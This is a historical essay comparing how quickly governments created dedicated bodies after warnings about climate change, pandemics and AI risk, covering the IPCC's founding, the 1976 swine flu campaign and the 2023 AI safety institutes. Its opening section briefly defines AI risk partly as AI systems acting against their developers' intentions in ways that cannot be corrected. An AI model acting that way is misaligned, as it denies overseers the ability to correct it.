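# From first warnings to government bodies: AI risk, climate change and pandemic preparedness compared

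## What counts as a first warning and as a dedicated body

Governments have set up specialised bodies for climate change, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), all of which could harm people in every country. Whether they acted much faster on AI than on the other two depends a good deal on what counts as a first warning and as a dedicated body. The usual account is that they did. Britain created a taskforce on the most capable AI systems in 2023, about ten years after AI risk gained organised advocates, while climate change and pandemics supposedly waited decades for anything comparable.

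Climate change here means the warming caused by the carbon dioxide that people add to the air when they burn coal, oil and gas. A pandemic is an outbreak of infectious disease that spreads across much of the world, and preparedness is the work done beforehand, such as watching for new pathogens, stocking medicines and deciding who will be in charge. AI risk is the possibility that very capable AI systems will cause severe harm, either because people misuse them, for example to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, or because the systems act in ways that their developers did not intend and cannot correct.

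People were grouping AI risk with climate change and pandemics well before any government had a body for AI. *Warnings*, a book by the former American security officials Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, lists seven possible catastrophes that experts had warned about, including pandemics, rising seas and AI, according to a review by Garber (2017). The blogger Dahlgren writes in *Is AI safety the new climate change?* that people have likened AI safety to climate change ever since the first prominent writing on superintelligent machines. Showing that governments responded at different speeds is harder than drawing the likeness, because anyone who measures the delay has to choose one event as the first warning and another as the creation of a dedicated body.

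### Isolated and organised warnings

An isolated warning is a published statement of the danger by one scientist or a few, with no organisation behind it. An organised warning, which can come most of a century later, begins when institutions, funders or official reports take up the danger and press governments to act.

Climate change is the clearest case. Grassl and Metz, in *Climate change*, date the first scientifically credible early warning to 1897. They appear to mean the work of the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, who calculated in 1896 that burning more coal could raise the Earth's surface temperature. Yet by their own account, Arrhenius was not alarmed by this and worried instead that Scandinavia would get colder. Later readers turned his calculation into a warning. In 1938, the British engineer Guy Callendar connected rising carbon dioxide with warming that had already occurred,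 but he failed to start a debate even among scientists, partly because his colleagues did not believe his carbon dioxide figures.

Organised warning came much later. International groups of scientists met at Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985, and *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* traces the founding of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to those meetings. The panel therefore took about ninety years to arrive if counted from Arrhenius, but only three if counted from the second Villach meeting. The arithmetic is correct either way, so the choice of starting point can make AI look fast or slow by comparison.

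Another reason to distrust the longer figure is that governments in 1896 created specialised technical bodies much less often than they do now. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a journal issue on expert networks, reports that the world had 70 independent countries with roughly 12 ministries each around 1950, and 140 countries with nearly 18 each by 1975. Between 1972 and 1982 alone, 118 countries established agencies for the environment and natural resources. A ninety-year wait that starts in the 1890s therefore partly reflects the time the modern administrative state took to develop, which AI's advocates never had to wait for.

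Isolated warnings about AI long predate the 2010s, so it is unfair to compare AI's organised advocates with Arrhenius's paper. The organised warning about AI also has no exact date. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, thinks it impossible to define that community precisely, because it is held together by shared concerns rather than formal membership. Dahlgren says the field came of age after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), but others could reasonably choose the founding of a research institute or the first large grant. The organised warning can probably be dated only to a range of years.

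There is nonetheless a precedent for dating warnings. For the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), experts on 14 hazards had to identify when the early warnings appeared and what people did about them. The volume dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896, the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, and a similar signal about chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer, to 1974. It acknowledges that "some may argue that important clues were missed earlier" in the case of chlorofluorocarbons. Its preface also distinguishes early warnings from "loud and late" ones, and raises the question of why governments so often ignored even the loud ones. This distinction resembles the one between isolated and organised warnings, though "loud" refers to how audible a warning was, not who backed it.

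### Kinds of dedicated body

A dedicated body is a unit that one or more governments create with its own staff or mandate for one named risk. This definition excludes older agencies that handle the risk among other duties. Garber notes that the American space, weather, disease-control and foreign-aid agencies all employed experts on the threats in Clarke and Eddy's book, even if those threats were always a low priority. If such agencies counted, almost any risk would have a body from the start, leaving no interval to measure.

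Even so, the definition covers institutions that have little in common. The most modest is the advisory committee, a group of outside experts who meet occasionally to advise a minister. It costs little to create, and the minister can ignore its advice.

An international assessment panel reviews other people's research on behalf of many governments and reports its findings, but does not tell those governments what to do. The model is the IPCC, whose 1988 mandate was to review the science of climate change, its social and economic impact, possible responses, and elements for a future international convention. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes that a large machine-learning conference do similar work for AI, counts six IPCC assessment reports in 37 years and notes that the panel describes itself as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Biodiversity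 and the ozone layer have similar panels, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) lists them all as possible models for a commission on AI.

A national technical unit does the testing and research itself. The AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023 are units of this kind. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank IAPS, groups them with Japan's institute and finds that all three are technical bodies inside government, with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They mainly test AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. They also work on standards and bring governments and companies together.

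A coordinating office sits close to the head of government and tries to make ministries follow one plan. It does little technical work. One example is the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which opened in 2023. Clarke and Eddy proposed a similar body, a National Warning Office in the White House that would be a focal point for all the agencies concerned.

A regulator, unlike any of the bodies named so far, can make binding decisions. A nuclear regulator, for example, can refuse a licence or shut down a reactor. The distinction is not perfectly clear, though, because IAPS includes the European Union among the jurisdictions with something like a safety institute, and the standards there feed directly into a wider regulatory process.

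These differences probably affect how long each kind of body takes to set up, even when everyone involved is equally worried. A single government can usually start a technical unit by its own decision, while an assessment panel needs many governments to agree on a mandate and a regulator normally needs a law. A comparison of Britain's AI taskforce with the IPCC may therefore show a faster response to AI partly because a national unit is easier to found than an international panel.

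A fair comparison can avoid most of these problems. It gives the start and end dates of every interval, so that a reader who rejects one date can recalculate the interval. It compares isolated warnings with isolated warnings and technical units with technical units, and it leaves a blank where a risk has no body of the relevant kind. It also reports several intervals for each risk. If AI has the shortest interval on every reasonable pairing of warning and body, the claim about its speed is solid. If AI leads only when the pairing uses a late warning and a weak body, the lead reflects those choices.

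### Experts, shocks and windows

Intervals measure how long something took but don't explain why. Three concepts from political science are relevant to the reasons, and each has a stricter meaning there than in everyday use.

Haas defines an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values, a view of what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) cites the example of nuclear scientists and strategists, who played a key role in the debate that led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Haas thinks such networks matter most when leaders are uncertain, perhaps too uncertain to tell what their own interests are. But he writes that decision makers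 often seek help only after a crisis or shock, and that the distribution of power still limits how much of the advice they follow.

A "focusing event" is one kind of shock. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the phrase in 1984 and used it loosely, for a disaster, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland narrowed it in 1997. Under his definition, as set out in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), the event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must cause or reveal possible harm to a definable place or group, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at virtually the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, a standard example, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. DeLeo and colleagues, Birkland among them, argue that COVID-19 does not meet the definition, because the pandemic was neither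 sudden nor confined to one area, and experts had expected something like it.

Birkland also refers to *potential* focusing events, since nobody can tell beforehand which disasters will change policy, and many do not. DeLeo and colleagues observe that school shootings attract attention but seldom lead to new policy. Signé (2026) reviews the research in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* and reports Birkland's finding that much depends on the setting, including whether organised groups are ready to mobilise.

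An event may open what Kingdon called a "policy window". He pictured policymaking as separate streams: the problems that officials notice, the proposals that specialists have worked out, and the political mood. For a short time the streams may meet, and then a stalled proposal can pass. Australian gun law is an example. According to *The ‘perfect storm’ of gun control*, national firearms policy had changed very little in the 65 years before a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996, and was then transformed in 12 days. The massacre supplied the problem. The Coalition for Gun Control was "primed and ready" with its demands, as the University of Sydney's *Port Arthur and the battle for tougher gun laws* (2021) recounts. The prime minister, John Howard, had just won an election, so he could not lose seats to a backlash from gun owners for some time.

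The idea of a policy window is attractive but hard to apply rigorously, because once a government has acted, it is nearly always possible to look back and find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge the complaint that researchers apply Kingdon's framework without defining or measuring its terms consistently, and they cite an earlier review which found that analysts used the same terms but defined them differently. Saying that a window opened for AI in 2023 explains very little unless the explanation also identifies who had which proposal ready and why politicians wanted it then.

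### Limits of a three-case comparison

Three cases are too few to separate the possible explanations. AI is newer than climate change and pandemics, its advocates drew on different networks and money, and its bodies cost little. If AI was faster, any or all of these differences might explain it. The cases are also not independent. People who want a scientific panel for AI cite the IPCC as their model, so AI may have moved faster partly because it had a climate body to copy.

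Another problem is that people discuss these risks because each became a major public issue. A sample chosen this way leaves out dangers that never got a dedicated body, as well as those that got one quickly and without fuss. The European Environment Agency's second *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) acknowledges a related bias. Most of the cases in its two volumes are "false negatives", where warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. The 2001 volume had left out false alarms, so the agency later looked for them and found few. That is some reassurance, though warnings that came to nothing are also less likely to leave a trace.

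Hindsight is the most serious problem because it affects the starting date of every interval. Arrhenius's calculation looks like a warning now because the planet warmed. Had it not, historians would treat the paper as a curiosity of Victorian science, and nobody would use it as a starting date. Later events have shown that the dangers of climate change and pandemics were real. The catastrophe that AI's early advocates feared most has not happened and may never happen, so it remains open whether their statements were early warnings or false alarms. One can still measure how quickly governments responded to them, but the length of an interval cannot show whether a quick response was a good one.

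## Climate change: from carbon dioxide calculations to the IPCC in 1988

The IPCC held its first session in November 1988, 92 years after Arrhenius's 1896 calculation. For about the first sixty of those years, scientists had reasonable grounds to doubt that burning fuel would warm the planet much, and for another twenty they had no agreed estimate of how much it would, so governments were not ignoring a known danger throughout that period.

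### Early estimates and the objections to them

Arrhenius was trying to explain the ice ages. He worked out how much of the Earth's outgoing heat is absorbed by carbon dioxide and water vapour, and concluded that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the surface by 5 to 6 °C. At the rate people burned coal in the 1890s, he thought a doubling was thousands of years away.

Other scientists doubted that carbon dioxide could have this effect. Water vapour absorbs much of the same heat radiation, and in 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström published laboratory measurements suggesting that extra carbon dioxide would make almost no difference. The oceans also hold about fifty times as much carbon as the air, so most scientists assumed that seawater would absorb any extra carbon dioxide. Skodvin's *Origin and Design* (2022) quotes the later view of Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist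 who became the IPCC's first chairman, that people discussed the idea for a few years but did not have enough data "to tell whether he was right or wrong".

In a 1938 paper, Callendar combined records from weather stations around the world with old measurements of carbon dioxide, and estimated that doubling the gas would cause about 2 °C of warming. The paper did not remove either objection. Even colleagues who believed his figures had little reason to worry, because he expected the warming to help northern farmers and hold back the glaciers.

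In the 1950s, the physicist Gilbert Plass refuted the objection about water vapour by using new infrared measurements and an early computer to recalculate the absorption layer by layer. High in the atmosphere, where the air is thin and dry, extra carbon dioxide does trap more heat.

In 1957, Roger Revelle and Hans Suess of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California examined how much carbon dioxide the oceans absorb. Dissolved carbon dioxide reacts with other chemicals in seawater, which limits how much more the water can absorb. A 10% rise in the air's carbon dioxide adds only about 1% to the carbon in surface water, and this water mixes slowly into the deep sea. Revelle and Suess still expected only a modest build-up of carbon dioxide in the air unless fuel use kept growing. They wrote that human beings were "carrying out a large scale geophysical experiment", and they seem to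 have been more curious than alarmed.

Only measurement could show whether carbon dioxide was accumulating in the air. Charles Keeling, a young chemist, began taking readings in Antarctica in 1957 and on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958. By 1979 the concentration had risen from about 314 to 334 parts per million. Charney, Arakawa and colleagues calculated in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979) that the added gas contained 42 billion tons of carbon, while fossil fuels had released about 78 billion tons over the same years. The air had therefore gained an amount equal to more than half of the fuel emissions, so nobody could still assume that the sea would absorb nearly all of them.

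Keeling's early funding came from the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a research programme that the American and Soviet governments supported partly to obtain data of military value. Climate change was a low priority for the programme. In *International Cooperation* (2026), an essay for the American Institute of Physics, the historian Spencer Weart judges that without this funding the signal might have come a decade or more later. The Cold War therefore influenced the timing of the climate warning, which is a reason not to treat the interval purely as a measure of how attentive governments were.

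In 1965 a panel of the US President's Science Advisory Committee included carbon dioxide in a report on pollution, and Revelle headed the group that wrote about it. The group forecast roughly 25% more carbon dioxide by 2000 and thought this might change the climate noticeably, but the models of the time were too crude to show by how much. The only remedy it discussed was scattering reflective particles over the oceans to send more sunlight back to space, and it did not suggest burning less fuel. An official body had now taken up the danger, but 1965 is a weak candidate for the start of the organised warning, because an organised warning also presses governments to act and Revelle's group hardly did that.

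### Cold winters and the first climate programmes

Climate change remained a small research subject, with only about 75 scientific papers worldwide in 1975 by Weart's count. Scientists were also newly unsure whether the climate would warm or cool, because industrial particles in the air reflect sunlight and cool the ground. Experts from 14 nations met in Stockholm in 1971 and could not agree whether this cooling or the warming from greenhouse gases would be stronger, but they all warned that severe change was possible.

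The first American climate programme owed more to cold and drought than to carbon dioxide. *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* (1995), by Hecht and Tirpak, two officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), traces the programme partly to a conference at Brown University where scientists concluded that the present warm period between ice ages was about to end. Several of them wrote to President Nixon. Drought in the Sahel and failed harvests in the Soviet Union had already pushed up world grain prices, and in 1974 the Nixon administration set up a group to coordinate the agencies that dealt with climate. The Commerce Department blamed the bitter winter of 1976 for more than $36 billion in losses in the United States alone.

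After more than two years of debate, Congress passed the National Climate Program Act, and President Carter signed it in 1978. The Act created an interagency Policy Board and a National Climate Program Office, which lasted until 1992. Federal agencies also funded a carbon dioxide research programme, led by the Department of Energy. By 1984 the programme's budget exceeded $20 million a year across six agencies.

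Under a strict reading of the definition, the 1978 office does not count as a dedicated body because it did not serve one named risk. It covered climate in general, including natural swings in the weather, and Congress created it largely in response to those swings. But it had its own staff and mandate, and it opened ten years before the IPCC. A looser reading would therefore date the first national climate body to 1978, only 13 years after the 1965 report.

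### How the Charney report reached 3 °C

By the late 1970s, several American studies had concluded that more carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. Frank Press, Carter's science adviser and director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wanted to know how far he could trust these findings, so he asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent assessment. Nine scientists, including Bolin, met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1979 under the meteorologist Jule Charney. They studied how the climate would respond if carbon dioxide rose on a known schedule, leaving aside how much fuel people would burn and what a warmer climate would do to society.

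Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts of heating to every square metre of the Earth, which Charney and colleagues call ΔQ. The planet then warms until it sheds the extra heat, so the warming is ΔT = ΔQ/λ, where λ is the number of extra watts per square metre that the Earth sheds for each degree of warming. If nothing changed except the temperature, λ would be about 4 and the warming about 1 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. That halves λ and doubles the warming to 2 °C. Snow and ice also melt, and the darker surface underneath absorbs more sunlight. Including this effect, the group put λ at 1.7, give or take 0.8, which gives a warming between 1.6 and 4.5 °C, with 2.4 °C as a likely value.

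Such a sum cannot account for clouds, because some kinds cool the surface and others warm it. The group needed general circulation models for that, computer programs that divide the atmosphere into a grid and calculate how air, heat and moisture move from box to box. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald had used one in 1975 for the first such simulation of greenhouse warming. Charney's group had five results to compare, three (M1 to M3) from Manabe's team at a government laboratory in Princeton and two (H1 and H2) from James Hansen's team at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York.

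| Model run | Land and sea | Seasons | Clouds respond to warming | Average warming for doubled CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Simplified | No | No | About 3 °C |
| M2 | Simplified | No | Yes | About 3 °C |
| M3 | Realistic | Yes | No | About 2 °C |
| H1 | Realistic | Yes | Yes | 3.5 °C |
| H2 | Realistic | No | Yes | 3.9 °C |

The report rested on less evidence than its later fame suggests. Only one of the five results, M1, had been published. Manabe's team had run M3 with four times the carbon dioxide, so Charney's group halved the result. The group left out a British model because its builders had fixed the sea temperature in advance, which would have largely determined the outcome.

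The group combined the five results into one range by judging in which direction each team was probably wrong. Hansen's model seemed to carry moisture too high into the atmosphere and to overstate the effect of melting snow and ice. Manabe's models seemed to err the other way. The group therefore took 2 °C, the lowest of Manabe's results, as the lower bound and 3.5 °C, from the more realistic of Hansen's two runs, as the upper bound. It then widened the range by 0.5 °C at the bottom and by 1 °C at the top, where high clouds made the answer less certain. The resulting range was 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with a most probable value near 3 °C. Charney and colleagues called their bounds "at best informed guesses". They were more confident that the warming would not be negligible, because they had looked for any overlooked effect that could cancel it and found none.

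They also explained why waiting for proof was risky. The upper ocean could absorb far more heat than modellers had assumed, which might delay the warming by several decades. People might notice nothing until the air already held enough carbon dioxide to make a considerable change inevitable. Charney's group gave no advice on policy. The report's best-known line, "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late", comes from the foreword by Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's Climate Research Board.

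If the ocean does delay warming like this, climate change is unlikely to produce a focusing event, at least early on. Advocates had to ask governments to act on a calculation before anyone could point to damage.

Four years later, in 1983, the Academy issued another report, this time advising patience. It confirmed that warming was likely but stressed the uncertainties. Congress had requested the study in the Energy Security Act of 1980 because it worried about the carbon dioxide that new synthetic fuels would release. The EPA's own study that year described a possible catastrophe. Hecht and Tirpak compare the Academy's report to a flashing yellow light and their own agency's to a red one. The reports differed less on the physics than on whether the remaining uncertainty justified waiting. In 1986, the Department of Energy was still arguing that the science could not support any policy.

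### Villach and a committee without money

International bodies had moved no faster. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for national weather services, convened expert panels on climate change in 1974 and 1975. At the First World Climate Conference, in Geneva in 1979, more than 300 experts from over 50 countries agreed that there was "serious concern" about human influence on the climate. The conference led to a World Climate Programme for research. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) points out that the conference did not call for any policy.

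In 1985 the WMO organised a meeting at Villach with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies. Experts from 29 countries came in a personal capacity, so they did not have to defend a government's position. They heard a recent calculation that methane and other trace gases could together warm the planet about as much as carbon dioxide would. The equivalent of a doubling of carbon dioxide might therefore arrive around 2030, when most of the experts had expected it to be about a century away. The group predicted that the first half of the 21st century would bring a greater rise in temperature than any in human history, and suggested that governments consider an international convention.

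Historians disagree about why the Villach group was so much bolder than its predecessors. Weart emphasises the new calculation. Franz, in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, gives more weight to politics: other international environmental problems were prominent at the time, and several scientists and officials were campaigning for action. The estimate of how much a doubling would warm the Earth had hardly changed since Charney, which supports Franz's explanation. But the new calculation put the danger several decades closer, which was a good reason for more urgency regardless of the politics.

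The best single date for the organised warning on climate change is probably 1985, when experts at a meeting in Villach sponsored by two UN agencies asked governments to act. Governments were not yet paying much attention. The legal scholar Daniel Bodansky notes that the American officials who attended had no instructions.

The three sponsors responded in July 1986 by setting up an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, and each chose two of its six members. Bolin, a member, later recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". It did not have to report to any government and had no precise list of questions to answer. Another member, Gordon Goodman, obtained a grant from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for two workshops in 1987, at Villach and at Bellagio in Italy, where participants proposed limiting warming to 0.1 °C per decade. Agrawala objects that scientists had no basis for such a general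 threshold, and that deciding how much warming society should tolerate was a value judgement outside their competence.

This group fits the definition of a dedicated body badly, since it had no staff of its own and one of its three founders was not an intergovernmental organisation. Counting it as the first such body would shorten the climate interval by two years.

### The American proposal

The IPCC began with a letter that Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, wrote after Villach to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, urging the United States to act. Governments had just signed a convention on the ozone layer, and Tolba wanted another on climate. The Policy Board of the National Climate Program, a body Congress had created after the cold winters, discussed the reply in 1986 and had to decide what to do about warming.

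Its members disagreed about whether to negotiate a convention. Most agencies were opposed, because they thought the science incomplete and the likely measures expensive. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. The EPA and the State Department liked the idea of a convention, but suggested that governments first carry out a joint scientific assessment, which all sides could accept. According to Hecht and Tirpak, some agencies saw an assessment as a way to "buy time", while others expected it to build support for a treaty, as the scientific assessments of ozone had done.

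The United States therefore proposed an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess climate change. The WMO's congress discussed the subject in May 1987, and shortly afterwards its Executive Council asked the Secretary-General to establish such a mechanism with UNEP. American officials worked on the details over the following months. In an early draft, Alan Hecht, Bo Döös and others at the National Climate Program Office proposed an "Intergovernmental Panel on the Assessment of Climate Change". Döös had borrowed the form from an intergovernmental panel that oversaw a weather experiment in the 1970s.

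### Hansen's testimony and the order of events

In June 1988, during the American Midwest's worst drought in fifty years, Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain that the unusual warmth of the 1980s was not due to chance. He attributed it to the build-up of greenhouse gases. Days later, a conference in Toronto called on governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% from their 1988 level by 2005. The IPCC met for the first time that November, though the hot summer was not necessarily the reason it was created.

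The dates rule this out. UNEP's decision supporting the new mechanism (UNEP, 1987) refers to the Toronto conference as a future event. On 25 March 1988 the WMO's Secretary-General wrote to ask governments whether they wanted to be represented on a proposed "Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change", so the panel already had its name. It had a secretary by May. The WMO's formal founding resolution, *Res. 4 (EC-XL)* (1988), gives only the year, but the argument does not depend on its exact date.

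Some of the confusion about the IPCC's origins comes from people close to the events. Michael Oppenheimer, a scientist who took part in the 1987 workshops, wrote in 1989 that Bellagio had led to Toronto and Toronto to the IPCC. But Agrawala shows that the WMO's decision of June 1987 came a few months before Bellagio and a year before Toronto. Hecht and Tirpak place the founding amid the public alarm that followed Hansen's testimony and date it to 1989, when the panel had already met.

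Hansen's testimony in the summer of 1988 sharpened the public debate, and Agrawala allows that events that summer may have increased governments' later interest in the IPCC. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, gave a speech on global warming to the Royal Society in September, and George Bush promised during his presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect". But governments had agreed to create the IPCC before this shock and possible policy window, so it is a poor example of an institution created because of a focusing event.

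### Heeding scientists or controlling them

Governments founded the IPCC partly because scientists had warned them and they wanted to listen, as another common account holds. Without Villach, Tolba would not have written his letter, and the Policy Board would have had nothing to answer. But simple deference to experts does not easily explain the panel's form.

The Advisory Group already offered governments independent scientific advice. Agrawala attributes the IPCC to Tolba's campaigning, the American government's dissatisfaction with the Advisory Group, and the quarrel among American agencies. He adds that the WMO and the United States reportedly wanted to stop Tolba from running climate policy as he had run the ozone negotiations. Because the panel was intergovernmental, its members would be states. The WMO's resolution describes the choice of representatives as "the sole prerogative of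 sovereign governments" and recommends that the representatives be as senior as possible. An annotated bibliography from the funder Open Philanthropy likewise says the aim was to "reassert governmental control" over the science.

The IPCC could issue a report only if every participating government agreed to the wording, and Weart thinks its designers meant this as "a recipe for paralysis". Some people in the Reagan administration may have hoped for that, but the EPA and the State Department supported the same proposal because they hoped it would lead to a convention.

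There is also less evidence on motives than the number of histories suggests. Agrawala and Skodvin both rely on Hecht and Tirpak for what happened in the Policy Board, and Skodvin also relies heavily on Agrawala. Hecht helped draft an early version of the panel, and both he and Tirpak worked for an agency on one side of the dispute. Agrawala describes much of the drafting as "shrouded in mystery". The documents show that governments would control the membership, but accounts of why the American agencies wanted this rely mostly on the recollections of a few participants.

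Other governments had their own reasons to agree. In the mid-1980s, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider doubted that the world needed another assessment. Bolin replied that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments made without their own scientists and policymakers. Energy was also so central to most economies that few governments would have left the subject to six experts. An intergovernmental panel could therefore appeal both to people who wanted more action on climate and to those who wanted less.

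Delegates from 35 governments attended the first session in Geneva on 9–11 November 1988, according to the contemporary account *First Session of WMO-UNEP Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*. They elected Bolin chairman and set up three working groups. Britain chaired the group on science, the Soviet Union the group on impacts, and the United States the group on possible responses, which would have to discuss a convention. The United States reportedly used its position to argue that further action was not urgent. By February 1989 the panel's steering committee, the Bureau, had agreed on a timetable for finishing the first assessment in August 1990 (IPCC, 1989).

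A government that wanted an international assessment could probably have proposed one around 1980. Charney's group had produced essentially the same estimate of warming as Villach in 1979, when the United States already had a climate office and a carbon dioxide research budget. Agrawala thinks the earliest realistic moment was just after Villach, because the science before then was enough to provoke interest but not serious international concern. The likelier reason for the delay is that nobody with Tolba's standing was yet asking for a treaty, so no government needed an assessment to offer in its place. Progress after Villach was fast. Agrawala credits the organisations involved with "uncharacteristic speed", and Bodansky also finds it striking how quickly the issue developed after 1985.

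## Pandemic preparedness: a new body after each outbreak

Nobody had to discover that epidemics kill people, so the history of pandemic preparedness has no equivalent of Arrhenius's calculation. Italian and Dalmatian ports were already quarantining ships in the fourteenth century. Governments took much longer to accept that they should pay for staff, laboratories and stockpiles between outbreaks, to guard against a disease that might not come for decades or might not exist yet. That idea has several possible starting dates, and some preparedness bodies are older than the warning that best fits the definition of an organised warning.

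### Quarantine rules and influenza laboratories

In 1851 twelve governments each sent a doctor and a diplomat to Paris for the first International Sanitary Conference. They hoped to agree on quarantine rules for cholera, because each port had its own and the delays were expensive for shippers. The delegates argued for six months, partly about whether cholera was contagious, and produced no treaty that lasted. A later conference agreed on a working convention in 1892, after bacteriologists had identified the microbe that causes cholera. In 1907 governments agreed to open a permanent health office in Paris, which collected reports of epidemics and oversaw the conventions. The World Health Organization (WHO) took over this work after it was founded in 1948.

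These institutions handled health in general, or tried to stop a few familiar diseases at borders without harming trade too much, but none was dedicated to pandemics.

Influenza killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, and the virus changes so quickly that a vaccine made for one strain may fail against the next. Vaccine makers therefore need recent samples from many countries. A World Influenza Centre opened in London soon after the Second World War, and in 1952 the WHO linked national laboratories into a permanent surveillance network. The laboratories collect virus samples from patients and send some to a few reference centres, and the WHO uses the results to recommend strains for the next vaccine. The network has its own mandate for one disease, the one most likely to cause a pandemic, and governments built it decades before scientists began campaigning for pandemic preparedness in general.

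### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976 the New Jersey health department sent virus samples from sick army recruits at Fort Dix to the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most of the recruits had that winter's ordinary influenza, but a few had swine flu, a virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests showed that it had spread from person to person and infected more than 200 recruits. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a recollection by the man who had just become head of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), describes the illness as mostly mild, with one or two deaths.

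The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), a later account by two people who ran the campaign, gives their reasons for acting quickly. People under 50 had no antibodies to the virus. In earlier pandemics, manufacturers had never had enough time to make vaccine on a large scale, and this time they might. But influenza vaccine was grown in fertilised hens' eggs, and the industry was about to slaughter its roosters at the end of the production season. Production could not then restart for several months. The advisers recommended vaccinating the population, though one of them wanted to make the vaccine and store it instead.

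David Sencer, the CDC's director, backed mass vaccination. According to the memo to the health secretary, "the Administration can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford announced the programme alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the two polio vaccines, and Congress budgeted $137 million. The CDC set up a special unit to run the campaign, with authority to draw on any of the agency's resources. The unit was arguably a dedicated body, and it was working within months of the first samples.

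The first serious obstacle was that manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover injury claims. In Sencer and Millar's view, this made the public think something was wrong with the vaccine. In January, before the outbreak, the CDC had proposed a law to compensate people harmed by vaccines, but the Surgeon General's office returned the proposal with a handwritten note saying "This is not a problem."

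The campaign vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, about a fifth of the population. The CDC's system for monitoring side effects picked up cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites an estimate that the 1976 vaccine multiplied the risk of the syndrome by 7.6 and caused about ten extra cases per million vaccinations, which would be roughly 450 among 45 million people. The risk was small compared with that of a pandemic, but swine flu had not spread beyond Fort Dix. Officials suspended vaccination on 16 December, and the pandemic never came. In February 1977, the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer.

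Califano then asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who studied the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they concluded that the experts had been too confident in theories based on little evidence. (One leading influenza researcher had written in the *New York Times* that February that pandemics came every 11 years.) Some had also seen the outbreak as a chance to pursue existing aims, such as showing what preventive medicine could do. Neustadt and Fineberg thought that officials had decided more than they needed to in March, when they committed to both making the vaccine and giving it to everyone without settling what evidence would make them reconsider. In their view, the officials had also paid too little attention to the press and to the health agencies' long-term credibility.

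Sencer and Millar grant that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate, and that Ford's visible role made the programme look political and made it harder to stop. But they believe it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake. The CDC feared that if a campaign waited for proof of wider spread, influenza would spread faster than people could be vaccinated. Sencer and Millar's figures give this fear some support, because even a campaign that already had vaccine needed ten weeks to reach a fifth of the country. But a stockpile would have saved the months needed to make the vaccine, and if officials had kept it in storage, nobody would have developed Guillain-Barré syndrome from it. Neustadt and Fineberg's complaint therefore seems right even if the government had good reason to order the vaccine in March.

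### From "emerging viruses" to a preparedness law

The modern warning about pandemics came after AIDS, which doctors first described in 1981. The virus had spread for years before anyone noticed it, at a time when infectious disease was supposedly under control. In May 1989 the virologist Stephen Morse chaired a conference in Washington on "emerging viruses", meaning those that are new to people or spreading to new places. Many come from animals, and scientists at the conference discussed how travel, farming and the clearing of forests gave them more opportunities to infect people.

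One participant, the Nobel Prize-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg, later co-chaired a study for the Institute of Medicine, the health arm of the US National Academy of Sciences. Its report, *Emerging Infections* (1992), called for better disease surveillance in the US and abroad, and for vaccine stockpiles and spare manufacturing capacity for use in an emergency.

The organised warning probably dates from 1992, when the Institute's committee, speaking for an established institution, told the government what to do. The 1989 conference mostly brought scientists together to persuade one another, and choosing it instead would move the date by only three years. A stronger objection is that officials had already been planning for pandemic influenza for decades, but the 1992 report broadened the concern from one disease to any new infection, including unknown ones.

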